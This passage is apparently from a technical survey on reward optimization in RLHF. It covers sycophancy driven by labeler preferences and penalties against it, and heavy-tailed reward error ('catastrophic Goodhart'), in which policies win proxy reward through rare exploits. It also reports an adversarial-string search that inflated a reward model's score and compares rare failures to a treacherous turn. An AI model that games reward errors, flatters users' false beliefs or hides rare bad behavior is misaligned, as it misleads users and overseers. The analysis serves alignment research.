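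where r̄ is the mean reward under the reference. An attribute therefore gains if it makes the reward more variable. For jokes at λ = 0.5, this term alone predicts a rise of 4.5 points, close to the true 4.6.

Optimization can therefore change an attribute even if it is uncorrelated with reward. Independence from reward prevents this, as the previous section showed, because m₁ then equals m₀ at every λ. For an attribute that is either present or absent, independence is also necessary for its share to stay fixed at every λ. Zero correlation and independence are easy to confuse because they are equivalent for jointly normal variables.

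### Selection in biology

Animal breeders have long dealt with unintended changes of this kind, which they call correlated responses to selection. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) quote Darwin's warning that anyone who selects for one peculiarity is almost sure to alter other parts of the organism by accident, because of "the mysterious laws of correlation".

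The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, expresses it in general form. Let z be an organism's trait value and w its fitness, meaning its contribution to the next generation. Let Δz be the difference between its offspring's average trait value and its own. With bars for population averages, as Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it,

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

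The covariance is the effect of selection. The last term, which biologists associate with transmission, covers everything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

If responses replace organisms in the Price equation and exp(λr) replaces fitness, mean fitness is Z and the covariance term becomes the identity for g. The transmission term is zero because a response has no offspring that could differ from it. A sentence is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. Soubki and colleagues, who derive the Price equation for language-model training and test it during training runs, explain that this holds for traits anyone can read from the text. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, such as activity along a particular direction, because an update can change how the model represents the same text.

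In breeding, offspring usually keep only part of their parents' difference from the population average. The breeder's equation, R = Sh², multiplies the chosen parents' difference, S, by the heritability, h², to give the offspring's difference, R. If the chosen parents are 10 centimeters taller than average and heritability is 0.4, their offspring are only 4 centimeters taller than average. A tilted policy keeps the whole difference, as if heritability were 1. It also has no equivalent of mutation, so it can't introduce a response that the reference never gives.

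Biologists also have a way to separate direct selection on a trait from selection on something that accompanies it. Frank describes a method that Lande and Arnold popularized, in which fitness is regressed on both traits at once. Applied to responses, with g for formal tone and h for accuracy, it gives

$$\text{shift in }g=\frac{b_g\,\mathrm{Var}(g)+b_h\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,h)}{Z}$$

where b_g and b_h are the regression coefficients of exp(λr) on the two attributes. If b_g is zero, formal tone moves only because it tends to accompany accuracy. The coefficients don't establish causes, however. Since exp(λr) is a curved function of the reward, b_g can differ from zero even when the reward depends on accuracy alone. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, stresses that a regression split of this kind only describes the change, and that a causal reading needs further assumptions.

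An experiment can show whether the reward responds to tone itself, which the regression cannot. A developer can rewrite a response in a plainer tone, keep its content, and score it again. Soubki and colleagues describe a biological counterpart: in 1982, Andersson shortened the tails of some male widowbirds and glued extra feathers onto others. Males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, which suggests that females were selecting for the tail itself, although Soubki and colleagues use long tails as an example of a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it. The tilt formula gives the same shift whether the reward responds to tone or tone merely accompanies accuracy, but the remedies differ. The first case calls for correcting the reward, while in the second a reference policy that can be accurate in any tone would remove the problem.

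Some biologists object that the Price equation is empty. Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than your opponent, which is true but unhelpful. Frank called the equation a mathematical tautology but doesn't consider that a defect, because rewriting a quantity in an equivalent form can reveal relations that were hard to see. For example, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the equation to treat natural selection, Bayesian updating and common training algorithms as cases of one process.

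The objection does apply to trained models in one respect. If we define fitness as the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, the covariance of g with fitness automatically equals the change in the mean of g for any two policies. The identity in terms of exp(λr), like the tilt formula itself, is testable only when we know the reward independently of the trained policy. We can then use reference samples to predict the change in the mean of g at every λ.

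### How labelers' preferences create the covariance

In RLHF the reward comes from people's comparisons of responses, so those comparisons can be the source of a covariance between reward and an unwanted attribute. Shapira and colleagues analyze this for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user's message conveys. When a prompt conveys a false belief, each response either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

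Suppose that labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. The reward gap between two responses then equals the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Averaging over all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{agrees}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid\text{corrects}]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}\right]$$

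If B is this average, the covariance between agreement and reward is p(1 − p)B, so a weak tilt raises agreement by about λp(1 − p)B.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect when λ is large. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, and the reference policy agrees with the user 20% of the time. A tilt with λ = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, which raises the agreement rate to 27%. With λ = 10, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the rate rises to 94%.

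When the preference varies between pairs, the win rate alone doesn't determine whether B is positive or negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses can win almost every comparison and still have the lower average reward, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, suppose every correcting response has a reward of 0, four-fifths of agreeing responses beat a correcting one 70% of the time, and the remaining fifth win only 2% of the time, perhaps because they are too servile. Agreeing responses then win 56% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.10.

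Although B is negative in this example, the tilt reduces agreement only while λ is below about 0.06. Beyond that, the servile responses have too little weight to offset the effect of the others, and at λ = 1 the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.87. As Shapira and colleagues say, B predicts the direction of change only for weak optimization. How weak it must be depends on the spread of rewards within each group.

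Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct four responses for which B is 0.316, yet the best-fitting reward is lower on average for agreeing responses, by 0.066. They also prove that if all true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average, then agreeing responses have the higher mean reward whenever B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, B must exceed 0.22, which corresponds to a labeler preference of about 56%.

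Labelers might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared mistakes contribute to the bias, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture. Either way, the bias is toward whatever the user believes, so a set of prompts that covers both sides of a political question evenly can still teach the reward model to favor agreement.

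### The smallest correction

To stop this increase, Shapira and colleagues look for the policy π that minimizes KL(π, π*) among those that agree with the user no more often than the reference does. If π* already meets this condition, it is the solution. Otherwise, the solution agrees with the user exactly as often as the reference does.

By Kullback's theorem from the previous section, this policy is π* with every agreeing response multiplied by a common factor exp(−η) and the whole distribution rescaled. The original tilt multiplied the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, so the factor must undo that, which requires η = log(m₁/m₀). Since the exponent is λ times the reward, the same policy results from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of each agreeing response:

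$$c=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The penalty is zero where m₁ is smaller than m₀. The correction preserves the relative odds under π* of any two agreeing responses and of any two correcting responses.

In the three-response example, suppose C is the only response that agrees with a false belief. At λ = 1, m₁ is 20.09 and m₀ is 1.45, so the penalty is 2.63. C returns to 5%, and A and B rise to 48% and 47%. The mean of the original reward is then 0.62, compared with 1.55 without the correction and 0.40 under the reference. Although the correction is the closest in KL divergence, it loses most of the gain because the only high-scoring response is also the sycophantic one. If half of C's reference probability belonged to a version that scored 3 without agreeing, the corrected policy would have a mean reward of 1.21.

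The right penalty also depends on λ. If agreement had the same rewards as the analogies above, it would need no penalty at λ = 0.1, a penalty of 0.50 at λ = 0.5 and 1.76 at λ = 1. If a developer chose the penalty for λ = 0.5 and then trained at λ = 1, agreement would rise from 10% to 28%.

Estimating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds average agreement steady over all prompts with a false belief. Agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They didn't train a model with either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

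Both versions need a way to detect during training whether a response agrees with the user. The detector could be another language model used as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a linear probe, which reads the attribute from the model's internal activity. People often imply their beliefs through framing, and a detector may not distinguish neutrality from soft endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect detector can exploit its errors.

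The covariance identity also applies to those errors, since agreement that the detector misses is another unmeasured attribute. Suppose 10% of reference responses agree with the user, the detector catches four-fifths of them, and every agreeing response has ten times the weight of a correcting one. Without a penalty, agreement rises to 53% of responses, including 11% that the detector misses. A penalty calculated from the detector's labels keeps detected agreement at 8% and limits total agreement to 25%, but missed agreement rises from 2% to 17%, which is higher than the 11% reached without the penalty.

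## Why the tail of the reward error decides what is selected

The proxy reward U is the sum of true value V and error X, so the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(λV) and exp(λX). A response can therefore gain probability because it is good or because the reward overrates it. Which effect dominates depends on how common very large errors are under the reference policy, and on whether they occur on good or bad responses.

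### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) that a draw exceeds x, for large x. Kwa and colleagues define X as heavy-tailed if, for every positive t,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty$$

The tail then falls more slowly than every exponential. A light tail falls at least as fast as some exponential.

| Error distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) | Tail |
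|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | light |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | light |
| Weibull, P(X > x) = exp(−√x) | 0.04 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | heavy |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | heavy |

An error above 100 is only a thousand times rarer than an error above 10 under the power law, but it never happens in practice under the normal distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these cases with one parameter θ, where the tail falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). The normal distribution has θ = 2, the exponential has θ = 1, and any θ below 1 gives a heavy tail.

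The tail decides whether the tilt's normalizer Z is finite. The average of exp(λX) is at least exp(λx) P(X > x) for every x. If X is heavy-tailed, this lower bound grows without limit, so the average is infinite for every positive λ.

A language model has a finite number of possible responses, so its reward cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes very large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

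They found no clear sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they measured, but they expect them elsewhere. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 forum version of their argument, gives several reasons. Agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator often reach values thousands of times greater than normal. A judge who rates on an unbounded scale might be manipulated into giving an enormous rating. An agent rewarded for its wealth might have a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account.

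### Independent error leaves the tilt of value unchanged

Suppose that V and X are independent under the reference policy, with distributions p and q. The tilted distribution is then

$$\pi^*(v,x)=\frac{p(v)\,e^{\lambda v}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda V}]}\cdot\frac{q(x)\,e^{\lambda x}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]}$$

V and X remain independent, and V has the same distribution as if we had optimized it directly with the same λ. If V is standard normal, its mean under the tilt is λ, regardless of the typical size of the error X.

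This result holds only if Z is finite and the developer chooses β. Many developers choose a target KL divergence instead, as Ziegler and colleagues did, adjusting β during training to stay near it. The error then matters, because the total divergence is the sum of the divergences in V and X. With a budget of 10 nats and no error, the mean of a standard normal V rises by 4.47. If X is also standard normal, half of the budget goes to raising X, and the mean of V rises by only 3.16.

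### Three kinds of error

Optimization can raise V without limit if V has no upper bound and the averages of exp(λX) and exp(λV) are finite for every λ. Normal and bounded errors satisfy the condition on X. Under these conditions, optimization is less efficient than it would be with a perfect reward, but more optimization always increases V.

Exponential errors behave differently. Let X be exponential with mean 1 and let V be standard normal. The average of exp(λX) is 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1 and infinite otherwise, so the optimal policy exists only for β above 1. Tilting turns X into an exponential variable with mean 1/(1 − λ). These figures are direct calculations from the tilt formula, not published results:

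| β | λ | Mean V | Mean X | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 11 | 8.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 101 | 95.9 |

As β falls toward 1, the mean error grows without limit, while the mean of V only approaches 1. When β ≤ 1, the objective has no upper bound, so no policy is optimal.

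If X is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β, so even the weak tilt produced by a large penalty coefficient doesn't define a distribution.

### Raising the mean at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues explain why the penalty fails. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

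The proof constructs the new distribution. Choose a number c and a high threshold t. Increase the probability of exceeding t from its tiny original value to c/t, and scale down everything else to make room. The relative odds within each part stay the same. Because a mass of about c/t has moved to values above t, the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}$$

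For a heavy tail, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. The mean still rises by about c, however large we choose c.

With the power law from the first table, c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the probability of an error above the threshold rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Errors above the threshold average 1,500, so the mean error rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, the mean rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

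The same construction accounts for the other two kinds of error. For an exponential variable with mean 1, log(1/P(X > t)) is t, so the divergence approaches c. Each unit of extra error adds one nat of divergence, so the extra error outweighs the penalty when β is below 1. At β = 1 the two cancel except for a small logarithmic gain, which still leaves the objective unbounded. For a standard normal variable, the divergence is about ct/2, so each unit of extra error requires more divergence as t grows.

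The next two theorems turn this into a result about language models. Theorem 2 covers light-tailed distributions, where a bounded divergence allows only a bounded mean, and the possible increase shrinks to zero with the divergence. A short proof uses the fact that the objective never exceeds β log Z. With V as the reward and any β for which its normalizer Z_V is finite, every policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]\le \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_V$$

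If V is standard normal under the reference, the best choice of β gives a bound of √(2 KL) on the increase in V's mean. A policy 0.0003 nats from the reference can therefore raise that mean by at most about 0.02.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 from distributions over numbers to policies over text. The construction multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the response's reward, so the divergence between the new policy and the reference policy equals the divergence between their reward distributions. The new policy's next-token probabilities follow from its probabilities for whole responses. This works because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

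Together these theorems show that if V is light-tailed and the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no divergence, and a true value no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization doesn't raise the true value, and more assumptions are needed to show that it lowers it.

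Theorem 4, the optimistic counterpart, states that if V and X are light-tailed, V is unbounded and U has a continuous distribution, then the mean of V under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The theorem also needs independence, as Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion.

The theorem is too broad as stated. An exponential error X with mean 1 and a standard normal V meet all its conditions, including the paper's definition of light-tailed. But no optimal policy exists for β at or below 1, and for β above 1 the mean of V under the optimal policy stays below 1. The published proof assumes that the tilted distribution exists at every β. A correct version requires the averages of exp(λV) and exp(λX) to be finite at every λ, which holds for normal errors but not exponential ones. With that condition and independence, the theorem follows from the factorization above, because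 a strong enough tilt moves V's mean past any given level.

### A rare exploit

With a real, bounded reward, an optimal policy always exists. Suppose the reward has a single flaw that adds M to the score of a fraction ε of reference responses, independently of their value. All other responses have no error. The tilt multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(λM), so the exploit reaches half of all responses near

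$$\lambda=\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{M}$$

If V is standard normal, its mean has risen by this same λ when half the responses use the exploit. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the increase is 1.38 for M = 10 and only 0.138 for M = 100.

V continues to rise after the exploit takes over. Once nearly every response uses it, the exploit accounts for about log(1/ε) nats, or 13.8 in this example, and any further divergence goes to V. Raising V by 3 takes 4.5 nats with a perfect reward and about 18.3 with the exploit present. A developer who stops at 10 nats never gets that far. The next table shows the result of spending 10 nats with different errors, again by direct calculation and with a standard normal V:

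| Error | Rise in V | Nats spent on V | Nats spent on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.47 | 10 | 0 |
| Standard normal | 3.16 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploit with ε = 10⁻⁶, M = 10 | 1.46 | 1.07 | 8.93 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 9.57 |
| Exploit with ε = 10⁻⁶, M = 100 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 9.99 |

We can treat a heavy tail as a series of exploits, each larger and rarer than the last. An error above M has probability ε = P(X > M), and for a heavy tail the ratio log(1/ε)/M falls to zero as M grows. Under the power law, the ratio is 0.138 at M = 100 and 0.0028 at M = 10,000. For an exponential error it is always 1, and for a normal error it increases with M.

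Suppose we cap a heavy-tailed error at some large value and gradually raise the cap. At any fixed λ, the tilted policy puts more and more of its probability on ever rarer errors, and its divergence grows without limit. To keep within a fixed KL budget, λ must shrink toward zero, and the gain in V shrinks with it, so in the limit the whole budget is used to increase the error.

A bounded reward guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but that policy may not be useful. Its usefulness depends on how rare the largest reward errors are compared with their size.

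### Selecting everything above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues find the same division when optimizing without a KL penalty. Their policy picks at random among reference responses with U at or above a threshold t, as an agent might if it accepted any sufficiently good option. They first published their results, with full proofs, in the 2023 forum post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

When V and X are independent, a response of value v passes the threshold with probability P(X ≥ t − v), so selection reweights V by this probability. Near v = 0, the weight is roughly proportional to exp(hv), where h is the rate at which log P(X > x) falls at x = t. Threshold selection therefore acts on V much like a tilt of strength h. As the threshold rises, the tilt gets stronger for a standard normal error, where h is about t, but weaker for the power law, where h is 3/t. Under the power law with t =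 1,000, a response with a value of 3 is only 0.9% more likely to pass than one with a value of 0.

For an exponential error with mean 1, h is always 1. If V is standard normal, the mean of V approaches 1 as the threshold rises, the same ceiling as under the KL penalty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove an exact version of this plateau for a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The plateau is the mean of that distribution tilted by the error's decay rate, which is 0.58 when the mean error is 1 and 0.90 when it is 0.1.

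Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions under which the mean of V returns to its original value as the threshold t goes to infinity. V must have a finite mean and a tail lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that the sum of two independent draws of X exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single draw does, because nearly every large sum comes from one extreme draw.

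The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges. For moderate values, the weight P(X ≥ t − v) is nearly constant, so selection leaves their relative probabilities almost unchanged. Very low values are already rare, and selection makes them rarer. For values between the moderate range and the threshold t, V and X must both be large, which is much less likely than a single extreme error. Values near or above t could pass without a large error, but V has the lighter tail, so they are too rare to affect the result.

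Theorem 6 covers errors for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. This condition excludes the exponential distribution, where the ratio is always 1/e, so it avoids the problem with Theorem 4. V then goes to infinity if it has a finite mean and no upper bound, whatever its tail. This happens because a response with one extra unit of value can pass the threshold with an error one unit smaller, and as the threshold rises, the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more common than the larger one.

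El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the proxy's error follows a power law and the true value lies between 0 and 1, stricter selection first raises the average value, then sharply lowers it to its original level. They suggest that this decline can begin early even when the proxy looks reliable. If the correlation between proxy and value is 0.99, their rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%. By the same rule, selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995 to be safe.

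They also tried log-normal errors numerically and saw the value rise, fall and then rise again to a higher level. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. Theorem 5 applies here because a log-normal variable is subexponential and their value was bounded, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

### When error depends on value

All the positive results so far assume that the error is independent of the response's true value, and there are good reasons to doubt this. When a response manipulates the person judging it, the manipulation both makes the response bad and makes its error large. A confident bluff is both less valuable and harder to score than a careful answer. In such cases, we need to know how often large errors occur and which responses have them.

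*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* includes a short proof that selection at a threshold t can't lower the mean of V if the error is independent of V. For any given error x, selection keeps the responses with V at or above t − x, and their mean value is at least the overall mean. Averaging over x preserves the inequality. Without independence, selection can lower the mean of V even if the error averages zero at every level of V. The same post gives an example in which the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size grows rapidly as V gets worse. High scores then come mainly from very bad responses with large positive errors.

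We can see the effect of dependence on the tilt by averaging over the error at each value. The weight on a response of value v becomes

$$e^{\lambda v}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda X}\mid V=v\right]$$

If the errors at value v are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s(v), this factor is exp(λv + λ²s(v)²/2). The error term in the exponent grows with λ², while the value term grows only with λ, so strong optimization favors the responses whose scores vary most, as with jokes in the previous section. This happens even though every error is light-tailed.

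Suppose half of the reference responses are careful, with a value of 1 and errors of standard deviation 0.5. The other half are bluffs, with a value of −1 and errors of standard deviation 2. The mean value is 0 before optimization. At λ = 0.5 it rises to 0.26, because careful responses gain probability. At λ = 1 it falls to 0.06. At λ = 2, 97% of responses are bluffs and the mean value is −0.94.

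Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to show that light-tailed, unbiased errors aren't enough to make V rise without limit. V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the error were instead independent of V, with that same normal distribution for every response, V would rise without limit. Removing the error outside that range prevents this, because excellent responses no longer get the large positive errors that let them compete with mediocre ones.

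V goes to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as they state. Among the responses with errors, those with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass, and at a high threshold this small difference determines which responses are selected. The KL-penalized optimum has the same limit. The mean of V is 0.46 at λ = 1, 0.49 at λ = 2, 0.77 at λ = 5 and 0.89 at λ = 10, whereas with an independent error it would equal λ. The counterexample still supports their point, since V stays below a fixed limit.

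In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study dependence more directly, using a value V and error X that are jointly normal. They prove that if V has the larger variance, stricter selection raises V without limit, whatever the correlation. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but this holds only under their variance condition. For jointly normal variables, a tilt shifts the mean of V by λ(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)). The sum in parentheses is always positive when V has the larger variance. But if V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each unit of λ lowers the mean of V by 0.5.

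The outcome is worse in the paper's heavy-tailed example. V is exponential with mean 1, and the error follows a power law, with large errors occurring mostly when V is small. If the error had the same distribution but were independent of V, the mean of V would return to 1 under strong selection. In this example it goes to 0, the lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

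El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can be unlimited. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is slightly heavier when the value is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the mean value of what is selected goes to minus infinity.

The theorems give much less guidance when value is also heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that a small KL divergence then guarantees nothing about V, which could even go to minus infinity. For threshold selection with independent V and X, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If V does, exchanging V and X in Theorem 5 shows that the error returns to its mean and nearly all the selection goes toward value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a similar division when both follow power laws. Among the top-scoring options, the correlation between value and the proxy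 goes to 1 if value has the heavier tail and becomes negative if error does.

Financial returns are a plausible case of heavy-tailed value. Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail but introduces another error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Kwa and colleagues accept much of the objection about dependence. Theorems 1 to 3 don't assume independence, so even under dependence some policies combine a high proxy reward with little divergence and no gain in value. Theorems 4 to 6 do assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues say real rewards seem to violate. They also use dependence to explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) saw true value fall under strong optimization, even though the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured look light-tailed. They suggest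 that the features that lead a reward model to overrate a response also make the response worse. They have no direct evidence for this and mention other explanations, including heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

Heavy-tailed reward error is enough to make the KL penalty unreliable. Light-tailed error can also make it unreliable if the errors are larger on bad responses, so a developer who has established that a reward model's scores have light tails still needs to know whether this is the case.

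### Whether training finds the bad policy

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that certain bad policies exist, but not that a training algorithm will reach one. Kwa and colleagues stress that other policies can also score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. When the objective has no maximum, training might move toward policies with tiny divergence and no gain in value. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could let value grow too.

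The policies with the least divergence are also the hardest to find. In the power-law example with a threshold of one million, the divergence was 0.0003 nats, but a reference response exceeds that threshold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Training that learns from sampled responses will almost certainly never see one. After a million samples, the largest error is likely to be around 100. Shifting 10% of responses to errors above 100 takes about 1 nat and raises the mean error by about 15. Raising the mean of a standard normal V by 15 would take more than 112 nats. So even with the errors that training can realistically find, raising reward through error takes much less divergence than raising it through value.

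Sampling can also produce such a policy without training. Zhang and colleagues analyze a rule that usually picks one of n draws at random but occasionally picks the highest. Applied to responses, the policy returns the best of n with probability 1/log n and an ordinary response otherwise. Its divergence from the reference stays below 1 nat for every n. With the Weibull error from the first table, the mean error keeps growing with n, rising by about 15 for n = 10⁶ and by about 29 for n = 10¹².

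Zhang and colleagues find that ordinary best-of-N is less vulnerable than KL-penalized training. Its mean proxy reward grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ), so it is finite at every N. But a large N works much like a high threshold, so if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, we should still expect V to return toward its reference mean.

Holding the divergence at a fixed target is one training setup that makes the bad outcome more likely. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the reward, a policy that must free some divergence for more extreme exploits loses far less reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary responses than by exploiting less often. They consider it likely, though not proven, that value ends up near its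 starting level.

Another option is to pass the mean reward through a function with an upper limit before subtracting the penalty. Above a certain level, raising the mean reward adds almost nothing to the objective, which then improves mainly by reducing the divergence. With a heavy-tailed error, the policy can keep its mean reward high through a few extreme responses and match the reference policy the rest of the time, so every near-optimal policy gains almost no value over the reference. Limiting each response's reward before taking the mean, by contrast, removes the heavy tail.

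Such a policy would be hard to detect by reading samples. In the example with a threshold of one million, it differs noticeably from the reference policy in about one response in 100,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* compares this with a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it can safely pursue a different goal. The rare failures look similar, but here the policy needs no hidden goal or awareness of being watched. They are rare because getting a high reward on a small fraction of responses raises the average reward with the least KL divergence.

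## Experiments on heavy-tailed rewards and on penalties other than KL

The tail theorems don't establish how the errors of real reward models are distributed. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence by measuring the scores of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model (1.4 billion parameters) and Starling 7B-alpha (7 billion). Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, though they are small and old compared with today's models.

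### Measuring the tails of two reward models

The first test used 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. The second used 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which Llama 7B-chat generated after an opening of five random tokens. Starling scored both sets, and the OpenAssistant model scored only the first.

Kwa and colleagues judged the tails mainly from plots. A normal probability plot graphs each score against the value expected at its rank in a normal sample of the same size. Normal scores fall on a straight line, and a heavier upper tail makes the right-hand end rise above it. The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores, divides each by the (k+1)th highest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law P(X > x) = 1/xᵃ, this average is about 1/a at any small k, so a graph of the estimate against k levels off, whereas for a light tail the estimate keeps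 changing with k.

The OpenAssistant scores looked normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimate settled near 0.20 over part of its range, which would match a power law of 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated over the rest. On text that Llama wrote, Starling's scores were close to normal and the Hill estimate never settled. Kwa and colleagues gave this result the most weight, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens, and concluded that the scores were light-tailed.

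The Hill estimator alone couldn't have established this, because it detects only power-law tails. The Weibull error of the previous section is heavy-tailed, yet its Hill estimate tends toward zero. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, which doesn't change the optimal policy. A third plot is better evidence. It compared the upper half of the scores with an exponential distribution, and for Llama's text it bent in the light-tailed direction.

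Random samples seldom contain extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them. To raise Starling's score, they ran 1,000 iterations of Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding strings that break a model's safety training. The best string scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70, or about −10 nats per token.

Suppose a policy gives this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its divergence from Llama is about

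$$0.01\,(1339.70+\log 0.01)=13.35\text{ nats}$$

The gain in mean reward is tiny, though the published arithmetic contains an error. The calculation is given as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but the left side equals 0.0190. The printed answer would be right if Llama's mean score were −0.3329, so a minus sign is probably missing. With either figure, the gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.002. If Starling's scores were exactly normal, a tilt with the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats would raise their mean by 5.2 standard deviations.

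These measurements are of the score U, but the theorems are about the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because the true value V and X could both be heavy-tailed only if their extremes canceled. They consider such cancellation unusual, but it could happen with manipulative answers, which might have a very low true value and an equally large error and so receive an ordinary score.

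The samples are also too few to cover the part of the tail that matters. A policy 10 nats from the reference can consist entirely of responses that the reference gives once in 22,000 tries, and 16,000 samples have only about an even chance of including one. An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million would have a 1.6% chance of appearing, yet in the previous section an exploit that rare could use almost all of a 10-nat budget. The search, by contrast, maximized the score without regard to probability, so it found a string that Llama would never write. The dangerous responses lie between these extremes, too rare for a modest sample but common enough for training to find.

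### What chi-squared charges for a rare event

If heavy tails occur, one remedy is a penalty that rises steeply for rare, extreme reweighting. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which a policy multiplies a response's probability. KL divergence is the average of log w over the policy's responses, while chi-squared (χ²) divergence is the average of w, minus 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that KL grows linearly with log w, while χ² grows exponentially. A response that the policy makes 22,000 times as likely counts as 10 in the KL average and as 22,000 in the χ² average.

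Now take an event with reference probability ε, such as a reward above some high threshold, and suppose the new policy gives it probability p and keeps the relative odds within the event and outside it. The two costs are

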